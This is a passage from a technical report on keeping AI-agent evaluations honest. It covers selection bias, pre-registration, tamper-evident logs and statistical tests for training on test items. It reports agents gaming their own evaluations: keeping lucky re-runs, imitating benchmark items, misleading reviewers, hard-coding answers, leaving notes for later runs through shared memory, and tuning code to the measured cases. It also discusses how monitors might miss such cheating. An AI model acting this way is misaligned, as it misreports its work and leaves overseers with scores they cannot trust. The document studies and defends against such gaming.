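Chen and colleagues also state what they used each dataset for. The agents tried to raise their scores on the three to five visible benchmarks. For each behaviour, the researchers then took the top three methods and chose the one that did best on a held-out benchmark, which they describe as a validation set. The test was Petri, which nobody had used to select anything in these runs. Petri is an automated audit in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge model rates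 the replies.

The distinction matters because picking the best of even three methods inflates its score. The visible benchmarks average around 200 examples each. On a set of that size, at a pass rate of 50%, the best of three equally good, independent methods would score about 3 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore report held-out results for the method that led the visible leaderboard, whatever its held-out score. That method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours.

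The methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri audits, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The visible benchmarks alone would have been much weaker evidence. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the data a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

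The comparison with humans is less certain. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, which they say biases it upwards. If 150 independent methods were equally good, the best would score about 9 points too high on one benchmark of 200 items, or about half that on the average of four. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas averaged 20%, which is far too large a difference to be luck. But Anthropic says the agents' lead over the *best* human idea was only 20%, and selection could explain part of that.

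Freezing each paper doesn't remove this selection bias. An agent wrote its fiftieth paper after seeing 49 results, and nothing limited the number of papers. The record shows how many methods the agents tried, so readers can adjust for the selection. A full registration would also set the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among the top three before the first attempt.

The capability check shows that a rule fixed in advance can still be too weak. It rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score was entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method would still pass if its score fell by less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

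In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri couldn't serve as an independent test, and the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

### What the cheating audit found

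After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' complete records, including their written reasoning, and rated how suspicious they were. Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged case in full and confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. That is an average of about four attempts for each of the ten behaviours, though some attempts fell into more than one category.

**Lucky re-runs** made up 26 of the 39 attempts. The agent ran the same model again, hoping that noise would raise the score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If an agent scores equally good models five times on 200 items and keeps the best result, it gains about 4 points on average. Re-runs were the only attempts that worked, and one reached the top three on its leaderboard. Repeating an experiment is good practice if the researcher reports the average, so it becomes cheating only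 when the agent keeps the best result. The entry on seeds and re-runs makes that difference explicit. The custodian can find repeats by looking for identical weights, or for identical code and data with a new seed.

**Copying the benchmark's format** accounted for ten cases, in which the agent created training examples that resembled the test and planned to describe them as generic. A list of approved datasets wouldn't expose this, because the agent writes the examples itself. The rule on permitted data has to cover imitations as well as copies, and someone with access to the benchmark has to compare the training examples with it. Even then, it may be hard to distinguish imitation from legitimate practice.

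Eight cases involved misleading the reviewer. One agent noticed that its idea closely matched a sycophancy test, and reasoned that it could defend the idea as a general pattern if it varied the wording enough. Tying approval to the exact code prevents the agent from getting one program approved and running another, but it doesn't help if the code matches the description and only the stated purpose is false. The registration should therefore define forbidden data by what it contains, and the developer should keep the agent's reasoning for later review.

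None of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues don't give the share of cheating attempts that their monitor would miss. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. The rule on re-runs depends less on what the agent discloses, since a log of everything the evaluator scored would show the repeats even if the agent never mentioned them.

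### Hashes and complete logs

A developer may not want to publish the registration before the run, since it could reveal plans to competitors. A hash commitment fixes the text without disclosing it. It relies on the fact that nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, at least with a modern method such as SHA-256. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer writes the registration and adds a long random number to the file.
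2. The developer computes the file's hash and deposits it with the custodian or a public registry, which records the date.
3. After the run, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The random number prevents a competitor from hashing every likely version of a short or predictable plan to see which one matches. The deposit has to be held by an outside party because the developer can change the date of a file on their own computer. The deposit record also has to show how many hashes the developer deposited. Otherwise, they could commit to ten plans and later reveal only the one that suited the results.

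The custodian should also deposit a hash of the sequestered items, so that nobody can swap them after seeing the final model. The scoring code needs a hash for the same reason. In ClawProBench, Xiao ties each result to the hashes of the benchmark and the scoring code and to the version of the software that ran the agent, so a reader can tell whether two scores came from the same test.

Hashes show that files haven't changed, but a developer also needs a record of how often the agent used them. The custodian therefore logs every scoring request, with the time, the run, the hashes of the weights and code, the set of items, the score and the reply to the agent. Each entry can also include the hash of the previous one, so that deleting or editing an entry breaks the chain, as long as someone outside holds a recent hash. At the end of the running example, the log should contain 201 scores on the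 search set, including the base model's, and five on the sequestered test set. Any other total is a deviation that needs explaining.

The scoring program should write the entry before it returns a score. Khurdi's system wrote its records only when a batch finished, so a pause and a crash left three of the development files without records. Khurdi could recover the models and settings from other files, but not the exact software version.

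A log covers only what passes through it, so a developer who has a copy of the search set can score candidates privately and leave no trace. This is a good reason for the custodian to hold both sets. The developer could also run the search ten times on similar public items, register an eleventh run, and give the agent its notes from the best of the ten. The sequestered score would still be a fair estimate of the final model's pass rate, because none of the earlier runs used the sequestered items. But it would be false to claim that an agent achieved this in 200 rounds, since the eleven runs took 2,200 rounds in total.

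A developer that registers every run can still mislead readers by publishing only the best result. Suppose it registers ten runs with ten custodians, each with its own sequestered set of 2,000 items. If all ten final models have a true pass rate of 50% on such items, the best score will be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average, even though every registration is genuine and every log complete. A single public registry that lists all of a developer's runs would reveal the nine unpublished ones, but not any runs the developer never registered. Billing records for computing time might reveal some of those, but a developer with its own hardware can keep such runs private.

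## Checking a finished model for training on test items

Many models come without a pre-registration or a complete log. A developer may download a model that someone else's agent trained, or take over a run with patchy records. They then have to work out whether the model learned from the test items using only the finished model and perhaps its code and logs.

Each statistical test for training on test items starts from the null hypothesis that the model did not train on them. A false positive therefore means wrongly concluding that a clean model did. Some of the tests need the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or word fragment) in a text, and these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

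| Test | Access needed | Null hypothesis | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test set | The model's answers | The model passes old and new items of equal difficulty at the same rate. | Set in advance, usually 5% |
| Item order | Token probabilities | The model finds the published order of the items no likelier than a shuffled one. | Set in advance, usually 5% |
| Planted markers | The model's answers | The answers are unrelated to secret targets drawn at random. | Exact |
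| Watermarked questions | Next-token predictions | The predictions favour neither half of a secretly divided vocabulary. | Calculable |
| In-context behaviour | Token probabilities | None stated formally | Unknown |
| Reproduction | Logs, training data and computing time | None stated formally | 6 of 64 in one experiment |

### Comparing public and fresh items

The best-known fresh test set is GSM1k, which a team led by Hugh Zhang wrote in 2024. Its questions are new but similar in form and difficulty to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Many models did significantly worse on GSM1k than on the GSM8K test set, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*.

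In the running example, the search set and the sequestered test set come from a random split, so they differ in difficulty only by chance. Suppose the final model has a true pass rate of 60%. The smallest inflation that a two-sided 5% test will detect 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000) = 4.3 points.

Suppose the model has memorised a tenth of the search set, or 200 items. It would have passed about 120 of them anyway, so memorising them adds only about 80 passes, or 4 points. The two-sided test would miss this about a quarter of the time. Because contamination only raises the search score, a one-sided test makes sense, and it would miss about one case in six. Reliably detecting a 2-point inflation with the two-sided test would take about 9,400 items in each set.

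Newly written items may be harder or easier than the public ones, so the tester also has to compare the suspect model with reference models that can't have seen the benchmark, such as models released before it. Suppose the suspect model scores 64% on the public items and 57% on the new ones, while a reference model scores 50% and 47%. The suspect's drop is 4 points larger. If the two models disagree on 30% of the items, the 95% margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 3.3 points, so the evidence of inflation is only just significant. The reference models should be about as capable as the suspect, because a change in difficulty doesn't affect every model's score by the same amount.

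For an agent's run, the base model is the natural reference, because its gap also includes anything it had memorised earlier.

Rewording the old questions is a poor way to make a fresh test set. Sander and colleagues cite evidence that training on reworded questions is enough to raise a model's score on the originals. Similarly, a model trained on the originals would probably keep part of its advantage on reworded versions.

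A significant gap shows that the public score is inflated, but lucky selection or answer recovery could also have caused it. To conclude that the model trained on test items, the tester needs evidence that neither of these could explain.

### The order of the items

A language model trained on a long document predicts its sentences more accurately in their original order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to detect training on benchmarks. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

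In the simplest version, the tester joins all the items in their published order into one text, computes its probability under the model, and repeats this for many shuffled versions. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 100. Smaller p-values require more shuffles and therefore more computation, so Oren and colleagues divide the items into about 50 blocks. Within each block they compare the probability of the published order with the average for about 50 shuffles, then use a t-test across the blocks to check whether the published order tends to be more probable.

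To validate the test, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, including ten small, deliberately planted test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower, but none of the three that appeared once. In another model, trained on one to seven copies of each set, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

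Oren and colleagues also applied the test to four public models and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.1%, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions called ARC-Easy. That is borderline after about 30 tests, and they advise caution about it.

The false-positive rate holds only if the items' order is arbitrary. Numbered questions or adjacent duplicates make some orders more natural than others, and Oren and colleagues suspect such problems in at least 14 of the MMLU test files. A benchmark's makers can remove the doubt by shuffling the items once before publication.

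The test is poorly suited to an agent's run. Training scripts usually shuffle the examples, often again on every pass, so no single order recurs for the model to learn. Many scripts also present each example separately, so the model never sees one item follow another. Paraphrasing the items also means that the training text no longer matches the benchmark. MiniMax M2.5's ten copies of the GPQA questions were well above the four-copy threshold, but if its script shuffled them, the test would probably not have detected them. The test is better suited to checking whether a base model's original training included the whole file.

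### Planted markers

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, put the evidence into the benchmark before release. They named the method after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. For a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, it works as follows:

1. The benchmark's makers choose eight phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling."
2. For each phrase, they draw one of the ten options at random and keep a private record of it.
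3. They add the phrase to a batch of questions and give the whole batch the drawn option as its answer, whether or not it is correct.
4. They mix these questions into the benchmark and publish it.
5. Later, they put the marked questions to a suspect model and note which option it picks most often for each phrase. A match with the private record counts as a hit.

A clean model can't know the draws, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of a hit on each phrase. This is true even of a model that always picks option A when unsure, because the randomness is in the draws. The number of hits therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least *t* hits is

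P(hits ≥ *t*) = Σ C(8, *i*) · 0.1^*i* · 0.9^(8−*i*), summed from *i* = *t* to 8.

| Hits out of 8 | Chance that a clean model gets at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.50% |
| 5 | 0.043% |
| 7 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million |

One of the tables in *DyePack* gives 5.02% for four hits, but the formula gives 0.50%.

Cheng and colleagues trained five chat models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, for one pass over a marked part of MMLU-Pro. The trained models got seven or eight hits, and the clean versions got at most one. When the researchers mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro items with 5,200 items from another benchmark, the contaminated models still got five to eight. The method did less well on one model, Llama 2, which got only four hits out of eight on open-ended questions, where the targets were opening sentences such as "Thank you for your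 question!"

The models in all these experiments trained on the complete marked file. If the custodian in the running example marked 200 of the 2,000 search items, each phrase would appear on 25 of those 200. An agent that trained on a random tenth of the file would use only two or three items per phrase, which may be too few to leave a trace. Cheng and colleagues also found that detection was weaker on smaller datasets.

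The custodian should leave the marked items out of the search score. A candidate selected for a lucky score is then no more likely than any other to match the secret draws, so lucky selection can't explain a high number of matches, which suggests that the model was trained on the test file.

An agent can also avoid the markers. If it runs on a strong model and answers the search questions itself, it will notice that many of the marked labels are wrong, and it may drop or correct those items. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee detection, but argue that having to remove the markers at least makes cheating harder. Benchmark creators also have to add the markers before they make the benchmark public.

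Sander and colleagues mark the questions, but not the answers, by having a language model reword each question. For each new token, a secret key and the preceding two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. The published questions contain more green tokens than chance would produce, though readers can't tell.

To test a suspect model, the benchmark's owner feeds it the questions and records its top prediction for the token at each position. Half of a clean model's predictions should be green. If 5,150 of 10,000 predictions are green, the p-value is about 0.1%. The owner counts repeated contexts only once, since repeats would make the evidence look stronger than it is. A company can also run the test on its own model without handing over the weights.

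Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied how often the benchmarks appeared. The green-list test's p-value fell below 0.1% once contamination had raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5%, while clean models had p-values near 50%. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival test, reports that the green-list test missed contamination that the rival test found when the watermark was moderately strong and the training data had four copies of each item in 2 billion tokens. The green-list test also requires the suspect model to split text into tokens the same way as the rewording model.

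An agent that writes its own answers can't remove this watermark without rewording the questions too. But Cheng and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the responses. The model then isn't directly trained to predict the questions, so the watermark would probably leave much less of a trace.

### How a model reacts to a similar item

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDeC, a test that works on benchmarks already in circulation. It compares how confidently a model predicts an item's text with and without another item from the same dataset placed before it. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the added example usually raises confidence because it shows the model the style and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds nothing new and tends to disrupt what the model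 has memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items on which confidence falls.

On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets the models had seen from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%. Many of the seen datasets were parts of large collections, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, news and product reviews, so the type of text could account for some of the separation. The researchers also fine-tuned four models on individual datasets, both seen and unseen, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time, which is fairly good evidence against that explanation.

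Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a red flag, scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and scores in between as ambiguous. These thresholds are rules of thumb from their experiments. A score of 85% does not mean an 85% probability of contamination, and the method has no formal false-positive rate.

A high CoDeC score also doesn't prove that the model trained on the test items. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a model also got a high CoDeC score on other MMLU questions it had never seen. In the running example, an agent that trained on legitimate practice items from the same source would probably raise the scores of both the search set and the sequestered set. CoDeC is therefore better at showing that a model has specialised in one kind of item than at showing that it trained on the test items. Comparing two sets from the same source can't reveal that specialisation.

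One model in the study, GPT-OSS 20B, scored above 99% on every dataset. Its developers had optimised it so heavily for chat and reasoning that it tends to stop partway through an ordinary passage and start a reply, and extra context made this worse. A tester should therefore include a dataset that the model can't have seen, such as a private document written last week, and distrust the method if that dataset also scores high.

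### How later training hides and revives contamination

The result of a test can depend on when someone runs it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once on clean data and once with five copies of the test sets from GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP mixed into the first 2 billion tokens.

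The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but their advantage faded to nearly zero as training continued on clean data. The researchers then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items. The contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 points in all but one reported case and by as much as 4.

When later trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the contaminated benchmarks. When later trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones, they also had a smaller advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that these models had learned something generally useful from the leaked items. The GSMPlus result is weak evidence for that, because GSMPlus consists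 of edited GSM8K questions and a model that had memorised the originals might benefit, but the HumanEval result doesn't have this problem.

None of the gaps is very precise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error on a single gap can be as wide as 3.8 points either way, using Kocyigit and Yildirim's method. They also trained each version only once, and their error bars leave out variation between training runs. The main evidence for the pattern is that it recurs across two model families and two subjects.

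If the pattern holds, testing only the base model isn't enough. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter base model was trained on the whole source years ago, but its scores no longer show it. Fine-tuning it on legitimate practice questions could bring back the memorised answers, and the agent would appear to have found a better training recipe. The agent's code would show no cheating, and the search and sequestered scores would rise together. Exposing the inflation would require items written after the base model was trained, or a base model with a different training history.

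### Reproducing the result from a short description

Bertran and colleagues test whether a model's training method can be reproduced from a short description. A sentence or two is usually enough to describe a good method, but too short to hold a table of memorised answers. One agent reads the complete record of a run and writes a description of at most 32, 64 or 128 tokens. A new agent, with no memory of the run, then trains a model from the description and the training data, without access to the validation data, the original code or the log. If the new model does about as well, the original score didn't depend on details of the validation items.

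The descriptions are very short. One for CIFAR-10 lists the layers of a small image network, the learning rate and the batch size, and says that training uses no altered copies of the images. An agent can rebuild a model from this because it already knows how people normally train such networks. New agents given an empty description only matched the original agents' first attempts, so the descriptions did convey the later improvements.

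The researchers tried to reproduce all 41 models that had set a new best score in ordinary runs, in which agents saw only scores. They counted a reproduction as successful if its validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original's, in relative terms. With 32-token descriptions, 38 succeeded. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the descriptions left out necessary details.

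The bad cases came from the experiment in which agents could read the validation examples. The researchers had made cheating more rewarding by shrinking some validation sets (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) and adding wrong labels to some tasks. Reproduction from 128 tokens failed for all 38 models that did more than 10% better on the validation data than on the holdout, and for 6 of the other 64.

Both rates are uncertain. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 91% to 100% for the detection rate and about 4% to 19% for the false-positive rate. But they were not independent, because many came from the same runs.

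The results also depend on how the researchers define overfitting. At a true pass rate of 60%, a model has to score above 66% on the validation data to count as overfitted. A model that memorised a tenth of the items and scored 64% would not count, but its reproduction would score about 60%. That is more than 5% worse in relative terms, so the test would flag the model and the researchers would record a false alarm. Some of the six false alarms could be cases like this. The perfect detection rate applies only to overfitting large enough to meet this definition.

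Reproduction can also fail when the original agent did not train on test items. The description may omit something important, the original may have had a lucky seed, or 200 rounds of small edits may not fit into 128 tokens. Conversely, a contaminated score can reproduce if the contamination is in the shared training data. If the agent trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public dataset with problems derived from HumanEval, the description would name the dataset, the new agent would load it, and the inflated score would reproduce.

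The researchers also prove a limit on how far the reproduced model's score can be from its true value. With 2,000 items, 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 31 points, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments. The limit also applies only to the reproduced model, not the original.

### When most runs are honest

A test with a 100% detection rate and a 9% false-positive rate sounds reliable, but most of its accusations can still be wrong. Let *π* be the share of runs that cheat, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of flagged runs that really cheated is

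*sπ* / [*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

If 2.4% of runs cheat, the rate of confirmed attempts in Anthropic's August audit, then 24 of every 1,000 runs cheat, and the test flags all of them. At its false-positive rate of 6/64, it also flags about 92 of the 976 honest runs. So 24 of the 116 flags are correct, about one in five. Given the uncertainty in the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags could be from about one in nine to two in five.

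The probability that a flagged run involved cheating depends heavily on the base rate of cheating, so a tester who doesn't know the base rate can't work out that probability from a flag. The PostTrainBench judge flagged Opus 4.6 in 14% of runs. If that were the base rate, about 63% of flags would be correct.

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the tester checks the 116 flagged runs with fresh items, using a one-sided 5% test that detects 83% of cheats. The tester would confirm about 20 of the 24 cheats and wrongly confirm about five of the 92 honest runs, so about four in five of the remaining accusations would be right. This estimate is optimistic because a candidate that scored well by luck tends to fail both tests, since its score doesn't carry over to fresh items and a new agent can't reproduce the luck.

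Planted markers don't have this weakness, because the custodian's random draws determine their false-positive rate. Even if a marker test with a threshold of five hits out of eight caught only 12 of the 24 cheats, it would falsely accuse 0.4 honest runs on average, so about 97% of its accusations would be right.

The tester has to decide beforehand how to combine the results. Accusing a run when *either* reproduction or the fresh-item test fails would raise the false-positive rate to about 14%, and only about 15% of the accusations would be correct. Requiring both to fail reduces false accusations but misses more cheating.

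### Reading the code and establishing proof

A flag is a good reason to read the training code and data. In the example, reproduction cuts the runs to examine from 1,000 to 116. If we assume that reviewers then recognise 80% of the real cases and wrongly condemn 1% of the honest runs, about 95% of their accusations would be right. The PostTrainBench judge does this kind of reading, but its error rates are unknown.

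The most direct evidence is a test item in the training data. A long, exact match and a log showing that the final model trained on that file establish contamination without statistics. The reviewer still has to rule out that the test item and the training text came from a common source. Oren and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading benchmark that will match any training data that includes Wikipedia because it was built from Wikipedia articles.

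Finding test items in the training data doesn't show how much they raised the score. If the code and data are available, the tester can delete the suspect examples, retrain and compare the two models. Sander and colleagues describe measuring the effect of contamination this way, by comparing runs that differ only in the contaminated data. Suppose the search score falls from 64% to 60% while the sequestered score stays at 60%. Even if the two models disagree on 15% of the search items, a 4-point fall is more than four standard errors. Repeating the training with a few seeds would rule out an unlucky second run.

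Without the training data, seven or eight marker hits are the strongest evidence, provided the benchmark's makers recorded their draws before publication and kept them secret. A very small p-value from the order test is nearly as strong if the makers shuffled the items first. Either result shows that information from the file reached the model, but not whether the agent loaded the file directly or picked up its contents from a public dataset, or whether it meant to cheat. A gap on fresh items, a high CoDeC score or a failed reproduction has too many innocent explanations to be conclusive alone.

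A clean result does not rule out contamination. Oren and colleagues point out that somebody could hide an encrypted copy of a test set in a model's parameters, and that this would be nearly impossible to detect even with full access to the weights. Tests can also miss ordinary contamination, for instance when each item appeared only once in the training data. The best evidence that a model was not trained on test items is a complete record of its training data. A custodian can search that data for exact and reworded test items, rerun the training from the archived code and check that the resulting model behaves like the one the developer submitted.

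## Where a fixed protocol fails in open-ended search

The mathematics behind a guarantee such as REUSE's depends on what feedback the agent receives and on someone counting every use of the test items. A developer who wants to draw a useful conclusion from the result needs other conditions as well. The full list is:

- The agent learns about the test items only through the permitted feedback.
- The error budget covers every use of the items, in all runs.
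- The agent can't guess the held-out cases.
- The measure of success stays fixed while the agent works.
- The items represent the task the developer cares about.
- Somebody can read the record well enough to notice when another condition fails.

A drug trial meets most of these conditions easily. They are harder to meet when testing an AI agent, because the agent can browse the web, leave notes for the next run and rewrite the outcome measure, often without breaking any written rule.

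### Information from outside the permitted channel

The counting arguments behind one-bit replies and REUSE do not account for anything the agent learns elsewhere, including answers it finds on the web and items it memorised in training. A web filter can block only the answers found on the web. *Glasseek* (2026) points out that a strong model may guess an answer from memory and use its searches only to confirm it.

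Files and memory shared between runs are easier to overlook. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a problem from a working app. The agents had to identify the Quran verses in a noisy transcript of someone's recitation and split the transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. At first the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with, and the failure reports printed the correct verse numbers. Codex's final programs each contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none.

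In a second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings, told the agents about the split, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The hard-coded numbers disappeared. They made all four changes at once, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

The researchers had not planned such strict isolation. One Codex run used a version-control database that it shared with other runs to read old logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. The researchers discarded the Codex run and started each later run from a fresh copy of the files with no shared history. Claude also twice saved advice to "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory, which never reached a later run only because the researchers didn't reuse folder paths. Neither action had been forbidden.

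Newer models also pick up information this way. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents had access to a scratch store that nobody had described as shared, and they found and used each other's results within 20 steps. This doesn't show that they meant to communicate, because under one version of the instructions, GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 trials where other agents could read it and in all 50 where they couldn't. The paper recommends treating any shared cache or folder as a communication channel and logging who wrote what.

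Two runs that share notes count as one long run for the guarantee. If a second run of 200 one-bit replies can read the first run's notes, its final model depends on 400 replies. Without a cap on improvements, the half-width then grows from about 19 points to 26.5. Isolating the runs prevents this as long as the developer knows about every channel between them, including memory that the agent's vendor stores under the user's account. Askarbekuly and colleagues have also released their dataset with its labels, so future agents may have trained on the held-out recordings, which isolation can't prevent.

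### Fifty runs and one test set

Suppose the developer repeats the 200-round run 50 times. The custodian scores each final model once on the same 2,000 sequestered items, and the developer reports the best score. Each run stays within its budget of one sequestered score. But if all 50 models have a true pass rate of 50% and independent errors, the best will score about 52.5% on average, and the usual 95% confidence interval around that score has a 72% chance of lying entirely above 50%. If every pair of models disagrees on only 20% of the items, the best score exceeds the true rate by 1.6 points on average instead.

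If all 50 runs finish before anyone sees a sequestered score, dividing the 5% error allowance among the 50 models can correct for testing them all, but it widens the confidence interval's half-width from 2.2 to 3.7 points. Choosing one finalist by its search score and sending only that model to the custodian is better, because the half-width stays at 2.2 points. If the search scores come from different search sets and aren't comparable, the custodian can choose the finalist on 1,000 of the sequestered items and score it on the other 1,000, for a half-width of 3.1 points.

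The problem is worse if the developer sees each sequestered score before launching the next run and adjusts the instructions in response, because the sequestered set then becomes a search set. By the same counting as for one-bit replies, 50 pass-or-fail verdicts would give a half-width of about 10 points, and 50 full scores would give one of about 31 points.

Askarbekuly and colleagues made a small selection of this kind. They used held-out scores to choose the best of their agents' programs for the app, and they acknowledge that the test data informed the choice. The chosen program's error score was 0.079, against 0.760 for the hand-built system it replaced, which they describe as a tenfold improvement. Most of that ratio depends on one recording. The held-out set had only two recordings that weren't recitation, and the old system's mistake on one of them added 0.5 to its error. Without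 that 0.5, the old system's error is 0.26 and the improvement is threefold, which is still much too large to come from picking a program that scored well by luck.

Reporting the best run also misrepresents the agent. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds that a few attempts are enough to pick good work, provided someone first checks that it followed the rules, but that ranking agent set-ups takes tens of runs. So running an agent 50 times is a reasonable way to get a good model, but the average of the 50 runs is the right figure for comparing agents.

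The budget therefore has to apply to the test set as a whole, with a single ledger recording every run by every team. A custodian can keep that ledger when the items are private, but nobody can keep one for a public benchmark.

### Held-out cases an agent can guess

A held-out test loses its value if the agent can work out what it contains. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied this with GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The study covered ten scientific-computing tasks and twelve cryptographic ones, and used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

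In each round, a model receives the task description, the best kernel so far and detailed feedback on the last attempt, and writes a new kernel. The system runs it in several measured settings, usually three, such as three problem sizes. The score is the geometric mean, across these settings, of the kernel's speed as a fraction of what the hardware allows, or zero if any output is wrong. A kernel that beats the best score becomes the new best. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego runs the final kernel once in a held-out setting, such as a new size or a different number system. Nobody told the models to cheat, and the task descriptions for the cryptographic suite required kernels that worked for any setting.

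Of 65 searches, 53 made the kernel at least 5% faster in the measured settings. Sixteen of those 53 (30%) did not transfer, meaning the kernel gained less than 5% in the held-out setting or gave wrong output. The table gives the mechanisms, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| Mechanism | Wins | Example | Measured speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured settings | 9 | Opus 4.7 added a fast path for degree 2, and the held-out case had degree 3. | 8.14× | 0.90× |
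| Wrong output from code the search never ran | 2 | Gemini used a wrong constant for the held-out number system. | 36.5× | Failed |
| Method suited to the statistics of the measured data | 3 | Gemini's method relied on evenly spread data, and the held-out data was concentrated. | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign | 2 | The held-out size had already reached the memory limit with the starting kernel. | 1.40× | 1.01× |

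Most of these are cases of fingerprinting, in which a solution detects the evaluated cases and treats them differently from all others. Some kernels did this with no visible branch. For example, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine that the measured setting used three times per thread and the held-out setting used 15 times. The new version was twice as fast in the measured setting, but in the held-out setting it ran out of fast memory and slowed to 0.34× the starting speed. The held-out setting never appeared in the model's reasoning.

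Four more kernels passed, but they had branches written for the held-out case. Three task descriptions had named that case by mistake, and Gemini's kernel for one of those tasks included a section labelled for it. The 30% figure therefore depends on which cases are counted. Removing the two benign cases lowers it to 14 of 53 (26%), and then adding the four leaked ones raises it to 18 (34%).

Gallego then reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the held-out case named and once with the name redacted. When the case was named, four of the nine kernels had a branch for it, and none of those branches appeared after redaction. GPT-5.5 still wrote a branch for a hash width it could have known from a public standard, but it tuned every width equally and the gain transferred. The pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine with the case named to eight of nine after redaction.

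Gallego emphasizes that GPT-5.5's held-out speed on a lattice-cryptography task fell from 2.31× to 0.68× once the leak was gone. But on the same task, Opus went from a failure to 2.29× and Gemini from 0.54× to 2.17×. With one search per condition, swings that large in both directions could be ordinary variation, so the disappearance of the branches is much better evidence.

The grades involve judgement too. An AI auditor assigned them and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI grader, working blind, agreed on 15 of 21 cases, or 18 of 21 counting only whether a case was benign. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one gave the same result, one used a different shortcut but had the same held-out slowdown, and one no longer produced a win.

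Gallego draws six rules from the study:

1. Check the task description for anything that identifies the held-out case.
2. Assume the agent can guess any case from a short public list. A size of 1,536 caught kernels that a power of two would have missed.
3. Don't rely on written prohibitions. One description banned fixed constants, so the kernel read the value while running and then branched on it.
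4. Search the code for branches on test settings, but expect this to miss cases like the multiplication routine.
5. Measure held-out performance as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels tuned to measured settings gave correct output but ran slower than the original.
6. Report why each win failed to transfer, along with the rate.

A developer who trains language models faces the same choice of held-out cases. If the sequestered items differ from the search items only in having five answer options instead of four, an agent can prepare for the change without seeing any sequestered items. A change in subject matter or style that isn't on any public list is harder to anticipate.

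### What one bit per round can reveal

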